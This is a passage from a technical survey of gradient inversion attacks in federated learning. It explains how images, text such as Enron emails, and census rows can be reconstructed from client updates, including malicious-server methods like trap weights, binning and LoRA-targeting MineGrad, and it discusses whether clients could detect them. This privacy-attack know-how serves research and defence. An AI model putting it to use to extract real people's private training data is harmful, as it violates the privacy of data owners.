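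Batch normalisation can provide a stronger constraint. Batch normalisation layers, common in image networks, rescale each feature by its mean and variance over the current batch. In some distributed systems, clients send these statistics with their gradients so that the server can keep global averages. *See through Gradients* (2021), by Yin, Mallya and colleagues, adds a penalty to the search for candidate images whose statistics at these layers differ from those of the private batch. It also adds a little random noise to the pixels at every step to keep the search exploring. The attack reconstructs batches of 224 × 224 images and runs for 20,000 iterations per batch.

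If clients don't share their batch statistics, the attacker can use the averages stored in the model instead. These describe the whole dataset, so they are less informative about any particular batch.

### Matching an update from several local steps

Let w₀ be the model that a FedAvg client receives, w_T its model after T local steps and η the step size. What the server can compute is

(w₀ − w_T) / (ηT) = the average of the T local gradients

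and the client calculated nearly all of those gradients at intermediate models that the server never sees.

Geiping and colleagues start from w₀, replay the client's training steps on the candidate image instead of the real one, and compare the total change with the observed update. For a single small photograph, replaying 100 steps did not make the reconstruction worse. However, the attacker must differentiate through every replayed step, so the computation grows with the number of steps.

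A cheaper approach is to compute the candidates' gradient at one stand-in model and treat the update as if it came from there. An earlier method, SME, looks for the stand-in on the straight line between w₀ and w_T. Xia, Yu and colleagues, in *NL-SME* (2025, revised 2026), let it leave the line, with a penalty for straying far, and use a pair of models on either side of it. With ŵ for the stand-in, v for w_T − w₀ and h for half the spacing of the pair, the attacker compares the direction of the update with that of

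½ [∇L(x′, y; ŵ + hv) + ∇L(x′, y; ŵ − hv)]

The search adjusts ŵ and h together with the images. Using two models works better than using one because the average of several gradients usually differs from the gradient at the average model. If an entry of the gradient were w², its values at w = 1 and w = 3 would average 5, but its value at the midpoint, w = 2, would be 4.

In the main tests, a client held 50 images and trained on batches of 10, for 20 passes (100 steps) or 50 passes (250 steps). The models were small convolutional networks with random starting weights. The table gives the average PSNR in decibels.

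| Treatment of the update | CIFAR-100, 100 steps | CIFAR-100, 250 steps | Handwritten characters, 100 steps | Handwritten characters, 250 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient at w₀ | 14.9 | 12.0 | 16.4 | 13.3 |
| One gradient on the line (SME) | 21.5 | 18.2 | 21.4 | 20.4 |
| One gradient on the line, plus a generative image model | 21.2 | 18.4 | 21.6 | 20.3 |
| Two gradients, off the line (NL-SME) | 26.1 | 23.9 | 24.2 | 22.7 |

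Better modelling of the hidden steps helped much more than the generative model, which made almost no difference. Leaving the line accounted for most of the gain, by itself raising the score on CIFAR-100 with 100 steps from 21.5 to 25.0 dB. Extra computation doesn't explain the result, since SME stayed at 21.5 dB when Xia and colleagues gave it as many gradient evaluations as NL-SME. An NL-SME attack took 25 seconds on a consumer graphics card.

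Running a hundred local steps therefore does not by itself protect a client with 50 images. But the server in these tests had the true labels, saw the client's update separately, and knew that the client had used plain SGD with a constant step size. It did not need batch statistics, which earlier work had assumed the server would have, an assumption other researchers criticised as unrealistic. Attacking untrained models also made reconstruction easier. In a smaller test on one client, every attack did worse after 20 rounds of training than at the start, and by then a replay method had overtaken NL-SME on PSNR.

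### Different data can give the same gradient

A perfect match doesn't prove that the attacker has found the right data. Without its bias, the toy model has a gradient of just one number, which is −18 for the true record, (3, 6). The records (1, 10) and (9, 10) give the same gradient, so an attacker who expects small inputs would wrongly choose (1, 10).

The extra equations from a real network rule out most false records, but some ambiguities remain however many parameters the network has. *Gradient Inversion in Federated Reinforcement Learning* (He and Anle, 2025) describes one that arises when agents learn from rewards. Each training record contains a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The model learns to predict a target, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, and the gradient depends on the reward and that value only through their sum. With a discount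 of 0.9, a reward of 1 followed by a state worth 10 gives a target of 10, and so does a reward of 5.5 followed by a state worth 5.

He and Anle call the false matches pseudo-solutions and use prior knowledge to exclude as many as possible. Their attacker already has 0.3% of the training data. The search penalises states far from the usual ones, rewards outside the possible range, and next states that contradict a learned model of the environment. Total variation is a similar but much cruder prior for images. All such priors favour the more plausible of the matching candidates, so they can exclude the true record if it is implausible.

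### When a generator supplies the picture

The strongest image priors are generative models. A generator G is a network that turns a short list of numbers, the latent code z, into a realistic picture G(z). The attacker can search over codes instead of pixels and minimise the distance between ∇L(G(z), y; θ) and g. This search has far fewer unknowns, and every candidate looks like a photograph, but the attacker needs a generator trained on images similar to the client's.

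Guo and colleagues ran an attack of this kind with BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet. The attack produced convincing pictures of the right kind of object, but not the client's pictures. When they replaced the client's gradient with random noise, the attack still produced such pictures, as long as it had the label.

So the reconstructed images came mostly from the label and the generator, and very little from the gradient. If the client's photograph shows a particular spaniel, a generator given the label "spaniel" will draw a spaniel, but not necessarily the one in the photograph. Similarly, a generator trained on chest scans could turn the label "pneumonia" into a flawless scan of a patient who doesn't exist. The label itself may be sensitive, but the rest of the image isn't evidence about the client. When Guo and colleagues attacked CIFAR-100 images, which differ from the generator's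 training data, the results didn't even show the right kind of object.

The noise test is a useful control for any attack with a strong prior, because only what the attacker recovers beyond the noise result can have come from the gradient.

An attacker can also keep the code fixed and adjust the generator's weights, which gives the search enough freedom to reach the original pixels. Guo and colleagues found that CI-Net, an attack of this type, worked only on networks with sigmoid activations. They attribute this to the sigmoid being nearly a straight line between −2 and 2, where most of its inputs fell. Another option is to train a network to translate gradients directly into images, but this requires data resembling the client's.

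### Cleaning up a rough reconstruction

Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025), in *GUIDE*, use a generative model at a later stage. They let an existing attack produce its rough images and then clean these up with a model that has learned what this attack's errors look like. The server prepares it in advance:

1. Collect surrogate images that resemble the client's, such as public photographs of other people's faces.
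2. Compute updates from them, just as a client would.
3. Run the existing attack on these updates, which gives a damaged version of each surrogate image.
4. Train a denoising model to turn the damaged versions back into the originals.

The denoiser is mainly a diffusion model, a generative model that learns to remove noise from an image in small steps. Carletti and colleagues trained it on roughly 100,000 pairs of images for each of two attacks.

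One was the Cocktail Party Attack on FedSGD updates from VGG16. It treats the gradients of a fully connected layer as mixtures of the images' features, separates them as one would separate overlapping voices, and then searches for images with those features. For batches of 256 ImageNet photographs, denoising raised the PSNR from 12.4 to 14.8 dB. It also saved computation, since denoising after 4,000 iterations gave a better perceptual score than the full 25,000 iterations without it.

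The other attack, ROG, searches for small 32 × 32 versions of the images and then enlarges them. In this test, the client had trained a face-recognition model with FedAvg, for five passes in batches of 16. Replacing the general-purpose enlarger with one trained on the attack's own output raised the PSNR from 17.8 to 19.5 dB. It also lowered DreamSim, a perceptual distance that is smaller for more similar images, from 0.56 to 0.30, which is the 46% improvement reported in the paper's abstract. When the client's faces came from a different collection than the surrogates, DreamSim still fell by 32%.

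The higher PSNR means that the denoiser moves pixels closer to the originals on average, which suggests that it doesn't merely add plausible but false detail. On the ImageNet photographs, however, DreamSim improved from 0.60 to 0.44 while LPIPS worsened from 0.48 to 0.54. Carletti and colleagues argue that DreamSim is closer to human judgement and that LPIPS is a poor guide to privacy leakage. They may be right about how similar the pictures look, but DreamSim responds to things like pose, perspective and shape, and a reconstructed face can have all of these right without being the face of any real person. For privacy, a more important test is whether someone could pick out the client's face from among others.

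The denoiser also depends on the rough image retaining some of the original. When clients added enough noise to their updates to defeat the Cocktail Party Attack, denoising barely helped, reducing the DreamSim distance from 0.87 to 0.84.

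## Recovering text from language-model updates

A photograph recovered with every pixel slightly wrong is still recognisable, but small errors matter more in recovered text. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens of thousands. For each token it looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, and computes with those. A gradient-matching search can change an embedding gradually, so it can end up between the embeddings for "benign" and "malignant", at a point that doesn't correspond to any word.

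*Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (2026) describes the usual way to recover text from a client's update. The attacker searches for embeddings that produce a gradient matching the client's, then replaces each with the nearest embedding in the vocabulary. If the search ends slightly off target, the nearest embedding may belong to the wrong word.

Gradient matching works poorly on long texts. *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) tested LAMP, a gradient-matching attack that also uses a language model to favour fluent wording. The gradients came from the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J-6B and were computed on film reviews of up to 512 tokens. LAMP's ROUGE-1 score was 0.32 for a single review and 0.01 for a batch of eight.

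More successful attacks take advantage of the fixed vocabulary. An attacker with a quick way to test whether a word was in the batch can try every word, whereas there are too many possible images to try them all.

### Embedding rows list the tokens

The model includes an embedding table with one row per token. As in the word-list example by McMahan and colleagues, the gradient is zero in the rows for tokens that don't appear in the client's batch. An attacker who receives the table's gradient can therefore tell which tokens the client used, however large the batch, but not their order or which sentence each came from.

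For many models, this list also includes tokens that were not in the data. A language model needs a table at its output to turn its internal state into a score for every possible next token, and models such as GPT-2 and Gemma reuse the input table for this. Every prediction gives every token some probability, so the output side adds a non-zero amount to nearly every row of the table's update. Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues measured the difference on short texts in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning* (2026). With Pythia-160M, which has separate tables, they found 866 of the 921 tokens used and no false ones. With GPT-2, they found 875 of 906, but only 21% of the tokens on their list were in the data.

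### Testing words against the attention gradient

*DAGER* (2024), by Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues, presents a test that doesn't need the embedding table's gradient. It uses the attention layers, through which a transformer, the standard type of language model, lets each token draw on information from other tokens. An attention layer begins by multiplying the embeddings by several weight matrices. One of them, the query matrix W, gives

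Q = Z W

where Z has one row per token in the batch. Each row has d entries, and d is called the model's hidden dimension. If E holds the rates at which the loss changes with Q, then

gradient for W = Zᵀ E

Every column of this gradient is therefore a weighted sum of the embeddings of the client's tokens. SPEAR uses the same structure to recover images.

Suppose d is 3 and the batch has two tokens, "fever" with embedding (1, 0, 1) and "cough" with embedding (0, 1, 1). Any weighted sum of the two has a third entry equal to the sum of the first two, so every column of the gradient lies in the plane of such points. An attacker who knows the plane can test every word in the vocabulary against it. If "rash" has the embedding (2, 1, 0), it fails the test because 2 + 1 isn't 0. A wrong word could lie in the plane by accident, but for a random embedding the probability is zero. In practice, rounding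 errors make the test inexact, so DAGER accepts candidates whose distance from the plane is below a small threshold.

In models such as GPT-2, the embedding also encodes the token's position, so the attacker can test each token in the vocabulary at each position. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and one sentence of 16 tokens, this takes 800,000 quick tests, far fewer than testing each of the about 10⁷⁵ possible sentences.

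The attacker then assembles the sentences by applying the same test to the second attention layer, whose inputs combine information from several tokens. In a decoder, the type of transformer that predicts the next word, the input at each position depends only on that token and earlier ones. DAGER can therefore start with a first word, try every possible second word, keep those that pass, and continue. In an encoder, such as BERT, the input at every position depends on the whole sentence, so DAGER needs a search that takes much more computation.

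*DAGER* reports ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 scores above 0.99 and full recovery of batches of up to 128 texts, ten times as many as earlier attacks could handle. The server only has to observe the updates. When the model trains on next-word prediction, the last token in each text stays hidden because the model has to predict it but never uses it to predict another token.

The test fails once the batch has as many tokens as the hidden dimension. If a third token with embedding (1, 1, 0) joins "fever" and "cough", mixtures of the three can reach every point in three-dimensional space, so "rash" and every other word pass the test. The smallest GPT-2 has a hidden dimension of 768, so the test fails at 48 messages of 16 tokens each. Bigger models expose bigger batches, and for GPT-J-6B the limit is 4,096 tokens, or eight documents of 512 tokens each.

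### Long documents in one batch

SOMP, the attack by Li and Li, ranks words instead of passing or failing them, and leaves the final decision to a comparison of whole sentences. It has three stages:

1. An attention layer consists of several heads, each with its own slice of the query matrix. SOMP scores every word by how well it fits the gradient slices of the most informative heads, how consistently it fits them, and how many near-zero values it produces in another part of the gradient. It keeps the best 960 to 3,200 words, depending on the batch size.
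2. It builds candidate sentences from these words with a beam search, which extends several partial sentences at once and keeps only the best at each step. The score combines the fit to the second layer's gradient with fluency.
3. It computes the gradient that each candidate would produce and picks the one closest in direction to the observed gradient. It subtracts that candidate's share, picks the candidate that best explains the remainder, and so on, refitting all the shares each time.

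Removing the third stage worsened Li and Li's results more than removing any other component, especially for large batches and long texts.

On single film reviews with GPT-J-6B, SOMP and DAGER had ROUGE-2 scores of 0.97 and 0.94. For batches of eight reviews, the scores were 0.74 and 0.39. (Elsewhere in the paper, the figures for eight reviews appear as ROUGE-L, so one of the labels must be wrong.) DAGER tended to merge reviews with similar openings, and in one batch it returned one review twice and failed to recover another. SOMP still recovered some meaningful text from batches of 128.

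The hidden dimension doesn't fully explain DAGER's decline. Its score had already dropped to 0.72 with two reviews, which total at most 1,024 tokens, a quarter of the limit set by GPT-J's hidden dimension. Li and Li used their own reimplementation of DAGER, which may be weaker than the original.

Li and Li also attacked FedAvg updates, using GPT-2 and short film reviews. With batches of four and a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, SOMP's ROUGE-1 score was 0.95 after ten local passes and 0.96 after 20. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the score was nearly 1.00. This makes sense because small steps barely change the model, so all the local gradients resemble the one at the starting point. Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on new data, commonly uses learning rates this small, so local steps may protect text less than one would hope. However, Li and Li don't state how many reviews the client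 held, which makes it harder to judge how difficult the test was.

### Noisy and rounded gradients

A strict threshold can miss the true words if a client adds a little noise to its gradient or stores it with fewer digits, because the words then no longer lie exactly in the right subspace (the plane in the example above). *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) replaces the pass-or-fail test with a search. The attacker starts from a random embedding and adjusts it to reduce its distance from the subspace, summed over the first 15 layers. A word that fits only roughly at each layer can still stand out in the total. The attacker repeats this from 500 starting points, keeps the best result, and looks up the nearest word.

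This is again a search over embeddings followed by rounding to words. It is easier than ordinary gradient matching because the attacker doesn't have to reproduce the full gradient and, in a decoder, can solve for one token at a time.

The table gives ROUGE-1 scores for TIGER and DAGER on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a decoder, with 16-token passages. The noise level is the standard deviation of the random number added to each gradient entry.

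| Noise level | TIGER, 1 passage | DAGER, 1 passage | TIGER, 8 passages | DAGER, 8 passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.97 | 0 | 0.84 | 0 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.94 | 0 | 0.28 | 0 |
| 10⁻³ | 0.71 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |

The paper's introduction says that TIGER scores above 70% at noise levels up to 10⁻³, but this is true only for a single passage. DAGER's zeros may understate its ability, since Kalikman and colleagues kept its first threshold at 10⁻⁵, and a looser one might have accepted some correct words. Even so, the noise levels in the table are too low to protect a small batch. In a separate test, noise had little effect on the trained model's accuracy until it exceeded 10⁻², so a client could add more noise than the table tested without losing much accuracy. Storing gradients in BF16, a common 16-bit format, reduced TIGER's score for four passages from 0.99 to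 0.95, but reduced DAGER's to zero.

TIGER also works on encoders. Many recent encoders don add position information to the embeddings, so DAGER's first test can identify the tokens but not their positions. For two passages of 16 tokens each, that leaves about 10³⁵ possible arrangements. TIGER instead adjusts the whole batch together. Kalikman and colleagues add a penalty when the reconstructed tokens don't cover the whole subspace, to keep TIGER from recovering the same passage several times. TIGER scored a ROUGE-1 of 0.60 on EmbeddingGemma-300M with 16 passages of 16 tokens each, compared with 0.23 for LAMP, but this advantage disappeared at a noise level of 10⁻⁵.

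The attacker in these tests knew the number and length of the passages. Kalikman and colleagues added noise without clipping the gradients or calculating a privacy guarantee, so they did not test differential privacy itself. Like DAGER, TIGER requires the number of tokens in the batch to be smaller than the hidden dimension.

### Fine-tuning with small added matrices

Many organisations now fine-tune large models with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights frozen. LoRA adds the product BA of two thin matrices, B and A, to a weight matrix, and the client trains and sends only B and A. For a hidden dimension of 768 and a rank of 4, A is 4 × 768 and B is 768 × 4, so the client sends 6,144 numbers for that weight matrix instead of 589,824.

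LoRA makes DAGER's limit much stricter. The gradient contains only as many mixtures of embeddings as the LoRA rank, so the test works only if the whole batch has no more tokens than the rank. Typical ranks are between 1 and 64, so even a single sentence can be too long.

Sami, Sen and Güler (2026), in *MineGrad*, get around this limit with a malicious server. Clients normally download the frozen model from the server, which can therefore plant weights of its own choosing. MineGrad makes most layers pass the embeddings on unchanged, so that the original tokens reach every LoRA matrix. Each column of B then has a gradient of the form

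Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ

where yᵢ is the embedding of the token at position i, with its position code included. The weight αᵢ depends on the product of two entries of yᵢ. The server chooses position codes that set these two entries to 100 and −100 at one target position, whereas ordinary word embeddings stay between −1 and 1. The target token therefore dominates the sum. The server rescales the result, subtracts the position code and looks up the word.

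One matrix of rank 4 reveals four tokens in this way, and matrices in four layers reveal 16. On five text collections, MineGrad recovered 16-token sentences from RoBERTa-base, an encoder, almost perfectly at rank 4. With a batch of several sentences, the server obtains the average of the words at each position. It can still identify many of them if it has also replaced the word embeddings with random ones, which are easier to tell apart. The attack found 98 to 100% of the tokens in batches of 8 and 42 to 52% in batches of 64, but it doesn't by itself show which sentence each token belongs to.

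The server sets whole blocks of the pretrained model to zero, among other changes, so a client that tested the model before training would probably notice the attack. Sami and colleagues argue, however, that phones train in the background, often overnight, and that the attack needs only one round. Capping the size of the gradients (clipping) stopped the attack, but adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 did not. Both results fit an attack that relies on very large gradients. LoRA's small updates therefore protect text well against an observer who uses DAGER's test, but poorly against a server that controls the frozen model.

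### A client that recovers other clients' sentences

The attacks described so far assume that the server sees an individual client's update. Other clients see only the combined result, which may be computed from hundreds of sentences, with far more tokens in total than the size of the model's hidden dimension. Shrikanth and colleagues showed that an honest-but-curious client can still recover many of those sentences word for word.

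The attacking client first subtracts its own contribution from the change between two successive models, as in the attacks by Melis and colleagues. This leaves R, the average gradient of the other clients.

Shrikanth and colleagues call the protocol FedAvg, but they model FedSGD, in which the global update is an average of one raw gradient per client, all computed at the same shared parameters. They also report unchanged recovery in 20 settings with different numbers of local steps and learning rates. Their derivation doesn't cover multiple local steps, and it should hold for them only approximately, as long as local training leaves the model close to where it started.

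Next, the attacker lists the tokens from the embedding rows and looks for clues about their order, one of which comes from the output table. For each token, the negative gradient of its output row is a sum of the model's internal states just before that token occurred, minus a background term that all the rows share. Suppose a client's text contains "the cat sat on". The attacker can run "the cat sat" through the model to get the same internal state the client did. The attacker then filters out the background and compares this state with the negative gradient of the row for "on". If the two point in similar directions, "on" probably came next.

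A beam search uses this clue to build candidate sentences, with a small bonus for fluency. In a test with 128 film-review sentences, the attack recovered 100 with both, 48 without the fluency bonus and none without the clue.

Most candidate sentences are false, so the attacker computes the gradient each one would have produced and compares it with R, token by token. For each token, the attacker finds the scale β at which the sentence's contribution would account for that token's embedding row, then checks whether the same β accounts for the total gradient at the first layer's output wherever the token occurred. The attacker accepts the sentence if at least three tokens pass, their scales agree, and one of those tokens is near the end of the sentence, which rules out fragments.

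A word that occurs in only one sentence passes easily, but a common word such as "the" rarely passes because its row mixes contributions from many sentences. Sentences with unusual names or numbers, which are often sensitive, should therefore be among the easiest to confirm.

Finally, the attacker subtracts the gradients of all accepted sentences from R and starts again, much as Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi do with images and tables. After each subtraction, more words occur in only one of the remaining sentences. In the test with 128 sentences, the first pass found 51 and seven more passes found another 49. All 100 accepted sentences were exact.

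Those 128 sentences had 16 tokens each, or 2,048 in total, which is 2.7 times the hidden dimension of the Pythia-160M model. The attack can exceed DAGER's limit because its second quantity comes from the feed-forward layer, which is typically four times as wide as the hidden dimension. The condition there applies to the number of distinct tokens, so repeated words count only once. But the method needs a "parallel-residual" model, in which the first feed-forward layer receives each token's embedding before attention has mixed in the others. Pythia and GPT-J have this design, but most language models don't.

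Shrikanth and colleagues report exact recovery of up to 80.2% of sentences from aggregates with up to four times as many tokens as the hidden dimension, and every sentence the attack accepted was correct (100% precision). Only one of their main settings, GPT-J-6B with 1,024 sentences (16,384 tokens) from 16 clients, has exactly four times as many tokens as the hidden dimension. In another series, with 512 film-review sentences of up to eight tokens, the attack recovered 43% when 64 clients supplied eight sentences each and 41% when four clients supplied 128 each. Spreading the same number of sentences over more clients gave no extra protection, although the attacker doesn't learn which client wrote which sentence. With 512 sentences of up to 16 tokens, recovery from Pythia-160M fell to 42 film-review sentences, or 8%.

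On emails from the energy company Enron, the attack recovered every text of up to 48 tokens in batches of 32, but its precision was 80% with a limit of 64 tokens and 67% with a limit of 96. A reduced version for GPT-2 accepted 57 sentences across all tests, of which 38 were exact, and on Mistral-7B it recovered 7 of 32.

The paper's comparison with earlier attacks is also somewhat unfair. DAGER, SOMP and an older attack called FILM recovered no sentence exactly in any setting, even with few tokens. But DAGER can't recover the last token in next-word training, so it scores zero on exact recovery even when it recovers every other token. Shrikanth and colleagues acknowledge this and also report overlap scores, on which their attack still did better in almost all settings.

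The attack needs little computing time. On one data-centre graphics card, it took 34 to 69 seconds for 32 sentences of eight tokens each and recovered 91 to 100% of them. For 64 sentences of 16 tokens, it took 11 to 19 minutes and recovered 84 to 100%. From 128 Enron emails, it reproduced a street address, phone numbers and a remark about a doctor's appointment.

Adding Gaussian noise to the gradients prevented exact recovery at every noise level tested, while clipping had no effect. The attack also failed when the server used FedAdam, which rescales each entry of the combined gradient so that little more than its sign remains. Shrikanth and colleagues caution that an attacker who accounted for this rescaling might still succeed.

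The attack never uses an individual client's update, so secure aggregation, which hides those updates from the server, doesn't prevent it. A server that sees only the sum could run the same attack without subtracting anything first.

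## Servers that alter the model to expose data

A malicious server can choose the model it sends to clients, whereas an honest-but-curious attacker has to work with whatever model ordinary training produces. Clients compute their gradients at the parameters they receive, so the server can control which neurons fire for which records and separate records that would otherwise stay mixed in the gradient. It can do this in a single round and to a single client, while the other clients train the real model.

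### Neurons that rarely fire

The trap weights of Boenisch and colleagues make isolation in the first layer more common. For each neuron, the server draws random negative numbers for half of the weights. It then reverses the signs of these numbers, multiplies them by a factor s slightly below 1, and assigns them in shuffled order to the other half. With four pixels and s = 0.9, the weights might be −1, −2, 0.9 and 1.8. A uniformly grey image then gives a negative sum, so the neuron does not activate. It activates only for an image that is sufficiently brighter where the weights are positive. Each neuron has its own random arrangement, so different neurons respond to different records.

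The attack is sensitive to s. With batches of 100 ImageNet photographs and 1,000 neurons, the server could recover 45.7% of the images exactly at s = 0.99, about twice the passive rate. At 0.97, hardly any neurons fired and recovery fell to 1.3%. At 0.995, nearly all of them fired, mostly for several images at once, and recovery was 5.5%. The server can tune s on similar public data or on records that leaked passively in an earlier round.

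### Sorting records into bins

*Robbing the Fed* (Fowl, Geiping and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that relies less on chance. The server inserts a fully connected layer in front of the model and gives all its neurons the same weights, which measure one simple quantity, such as the image's average brightness. Only the biases differ, so each neuron fires above a different brightness threshold.

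Suppose three neurons have thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and the batch contains images with brightness 0.4, 0.6 and 0.65. The first neuron fires for all three images and the second for the two brighter ones. If the next layer weights both neurons equally, subtracting the second neuron's gradients from the first's leaves only the contribution of the image at 0.4, and dividing the remaining weight gradient by the remaining bias gradient recovers it. The other two images stay mixed because they fall in the same bin, between 0.5 and 0.7. The server therefore uses a rough estimate of how brightness is distributed to space the thresholds so that each bin should contain an equal share of the data.

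With 128 bins in front of a ResNet-18, the attack recovered most of a batch of 64 ImageNet photographs almost perfectly, with an average PSNR of 76 dB. Larger batches need more bins, but a server can recover a single image with just one narrow bin. Fowl and colleagues recovered a photograph of a minibus, including its number plate, from a gradient averaged over 16,384 images. They calculate that a well-chosen bin isolates an image in one out of four batches, regardless of batch size. They count every way of filling the bins as equally likely. If images fall into bins independently, the best chance is about 37%.

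### Magnifying one record's gradient

In *Fishing for User Data in Large-Batch Federated Learning via Gradient Magnification*, Wen, Geiping and colleagues (2022) describe an attack in which the server changes only the last layer of an existing classifier. The gradient for all earlier layers passes back through this layer's weights. Backpropagation multiplies each class's weights by the predicted probability of that class, or by that probability minus 1 for the true class.

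The server picks a target class and sets the weights of all other classes to zero, so only the target's weights carry any signal. It also sets the other classes' biases so high that the model gives the target a probability near zero. Each image's contribution to the gradient is then multiplied by about −1 if the image belongs to the target class and about 0 otherwise, so the batch's gradient is nearly that of the target images alone.

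If the batch contains several images of the target class, the server makes that class's score depend on a single feature, with a cut-off. The model classifies images above the cut-off with high confidence, so their gradients vanish. The server can then work out the average feature value of the images below the cut-off and use it as the next round's cut-off. Each round roughly halves the group, so when a client held 256 images of one class, it took eight rounds on average to isolate a single image. When the clients are phones, the server is unlikely to query the same one twice, but it can estimate the feature's distribution from some users and set one cut-off for the rest. In a test with batches of ten, this isolated exactly one image 39% of the time.

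The server then has one image's gradient, from which it must still reconstruct the image by searching. In batches of 32, the best reconstruction improved only from 14.0 to 17.4 dB, measured by a version of PSNR that aligns the images first. The method also exposes some people sooner than others. Isolating an image with an extreme feature value takes about log n rounds, while isolating one in the middle of the group takes about n log n.

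### Proving that a table row is genuine

An attacker who reconstructs a photograph can usually see whether it worked. A row of a census table gives no such clue, because a blend of two people's ages, working hours and incomes may look like a third person. Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No More Guessing*, present an attack that tests each recovered row without access to the original data. It proceeds as follows:

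1. The server gives every neuron in the first layer the same weights and a different bias. The neurons' boundaries are then parallel planes that cut the client's records into slices.
2. It sets the later layers so that each neuron affects the model's output at a fixed rate, whatever the record. After dividing each neuron's gradient by that rate, it subtracts neighbouring neurons' gradients. This leaves a weighted sum of the records in the slice between them, or zero if the slice is empty.
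3. In the next round, it places more planes inside every slice that isn't empty and redraws the last layer's weights at random, which changes the weighting of the records.
4. It compares each slice's old sum with the new ones.

Suppose a slice's sum was (0.4, 0.2), and in the next round all of its contents fall into one new slice with the sum (0.6, 0.3). The two sums point in the same direction, so the slice contains only one record, and each sum is a multiple of it. The bias gradients give the multiple for the second sum, 0.3, and dividing by it recovers the record, (2, 1). If the slice had contained both (2, 1) and (1, 3), the sums might have been 0.2 × (2, 1) + 0.1 × (1, 3) = (0.5, 0.5) and then 0.1 × (2, 1) + 0.3 × (1, 3) = (0.5, 1). These point in different directions, so the server must cut the slice again.

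More generally, with probability one, the old sum is a combination of the new ones only if each new slice contains at most one record. The proof assumes that the records in a slice are linearly independent, so two identical records would look like one. Because each slice lies between two planes, the attack can isolate records in the middle of the data, which the convex-hull bound shows cannot be isolated from a single gradient.

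The attack recovered all 2,048 rows taken from ACS Income, a table of US census records, within 11 rounds and had verified them by round 12. It also recovered the income figure that the model was learning to predict. The group's 2025 attack, *Cutting Through Privacy*, took 20 rounds, even when given the distance between the closest records. After four rounds it had recovered nearly 1,000 correct rows, more than the new attack had by then, but it had also produced about 430 false ones, with no way to tell which were which. The new attack produced no false rows in this test.

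The main experiments use FedSGD with the client's whole dataset as one batch, so every round uses the same records. This setup fits a hospital in a consortium better than a phone. The model must also begin with a fully connected layer followed by ReLU.

### Recovering inputs from deep inside a network

In most image models, binning can recover only the inputs to a late fully connected layer, not the images. Earlier attacks avoided this limit by altering the convolutional layers to pass the image through unchanged. This fails on normalised data because about half the values are negative, and ReLU sets those to zero.

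Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ARES*, have the server fill the first convolutional layer with random weights and make only the remaining ones pass their input on. Each number that reaches the fully connected layer is then a random mixture of pixels, and losing half of the mixtures matters less than losing half of the pixels. The attacker reconstructs the image with compressed sensing, a method for recovering a signal from too few measurements when the signal is simple in some description. Photographs are simple as sums of wave patterns, the description JPEG files use, because most patterns have a weight near zero. With h for the recovered layer inputs, α for the pattern weights, A for the known map from these to the random mixtures, b for the biases and μ for a factor that approximates the effect of ReLU, the attacker minimises

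‖α‖₁ + ‖h − μAα − μb‖₂

The first term favours few patterns and the second favours agreement with the measurements.

The table gives the average PSNR in decibels on a small four-layer convolutional network. The baseline is the binning method of Fowl and colleagues, applied to the existing fully connected layer.

| Data and attack | 32 images | 64 images | 256 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ARES | 104.9 | 90.7 | 41.6 |
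| ImageNet, binning | 16.6 | 15.2 | 14.9 |
| Skin lesions, ARES | 120.9 | 70.0 | 37.7 |
| Skin lesions, binning | 15.3 | 15.0 | 15.0 |

A reconstruction near 100 dB is practically an exact copy. The averages at 256 images probably combine such copies with failures, since more images share a bin in large batches. The comparison somewhat favors ARES, because the binning method reached 76 dB on 64 images when it used its own inserted layer. But ARES gets its results without changing the architecture. The theoretical guarantee is much weaker than the experimental results. Gong and colleagues translate an error bound of 0.25 into at least 54 dB, which is right for pixel values from 0 to 255, but it would be 6 dB for values from 0 to 1.

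### Whether clients would notice

Wang and Li (2025), in *Hear No Evil*, argue that such attacks can't be both effective and stealthy, and so pose no serious threat in practice. Their argument is strongest for attacks that insert layers. When a client loads the server's parameters into its own copy of the agreed model, common software either reports an error or ignores a layer it doesn't recognise. This protects a hospital that has its own copy, but not a phone that also gets its training program from the server.

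Changing only the parameters avoids that error but leaves other traces. Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, point out that binning attacks give many neurons identical weights, which ordinary training practically never does. Their check measures how far apart the neurons' weights are, how many are independent, how varied the values are, and whether the biases are sorted or evenly spaced. ARES uses identical weights in its fully connected layer, and the verifiable attack uses them in the first layer, so both have the pattern this check tests for. A server could try to hide the pattern by shuffling the bins, adding random neurons that do no sorting, and keeping the layer ordinary until the round of the attack, as Fowl and colleagues suggested.

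Trap weights are less obvious. Boenisch and colleagues argue that a client can't be certain whether unusual weights come from tampering or from training on other people's data, which it never sees. With s close to 1, the overall distribution of the weights looks almost normal. However, their published method makes each positive weight in a neuron exactly s times the size of one of the negative weights. A client that sorted the positive and negative weights by size and compared them would find this pattern at once, although a server could remove it by drawing the two sets separately.

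Attacks are hardest to spot in the weights when the server trains them instead of designing them by hand. SEER, by Garov and colleagues, trains the model together with a secret decoder that extracts, for example, the darkest image in a batch. It succeeded more than 90% of the time with batches of 512. Wang and Li reply that SEER depends on batch normalisation, which many newer models have dropped, and that several local training steps would overwrite the server's changes. They calculate that without batch normalisation, the chance of isolating one image falls to about 37%. Even at that rate, five attacks on independent batches would isolate at least one image about 90% of the time. Local steps also don't stop every altered model from exposing data. On a fully connected network trained on CIFAR-10, trap weights exposed 58% of a client's images after one local pass and 62% after five.

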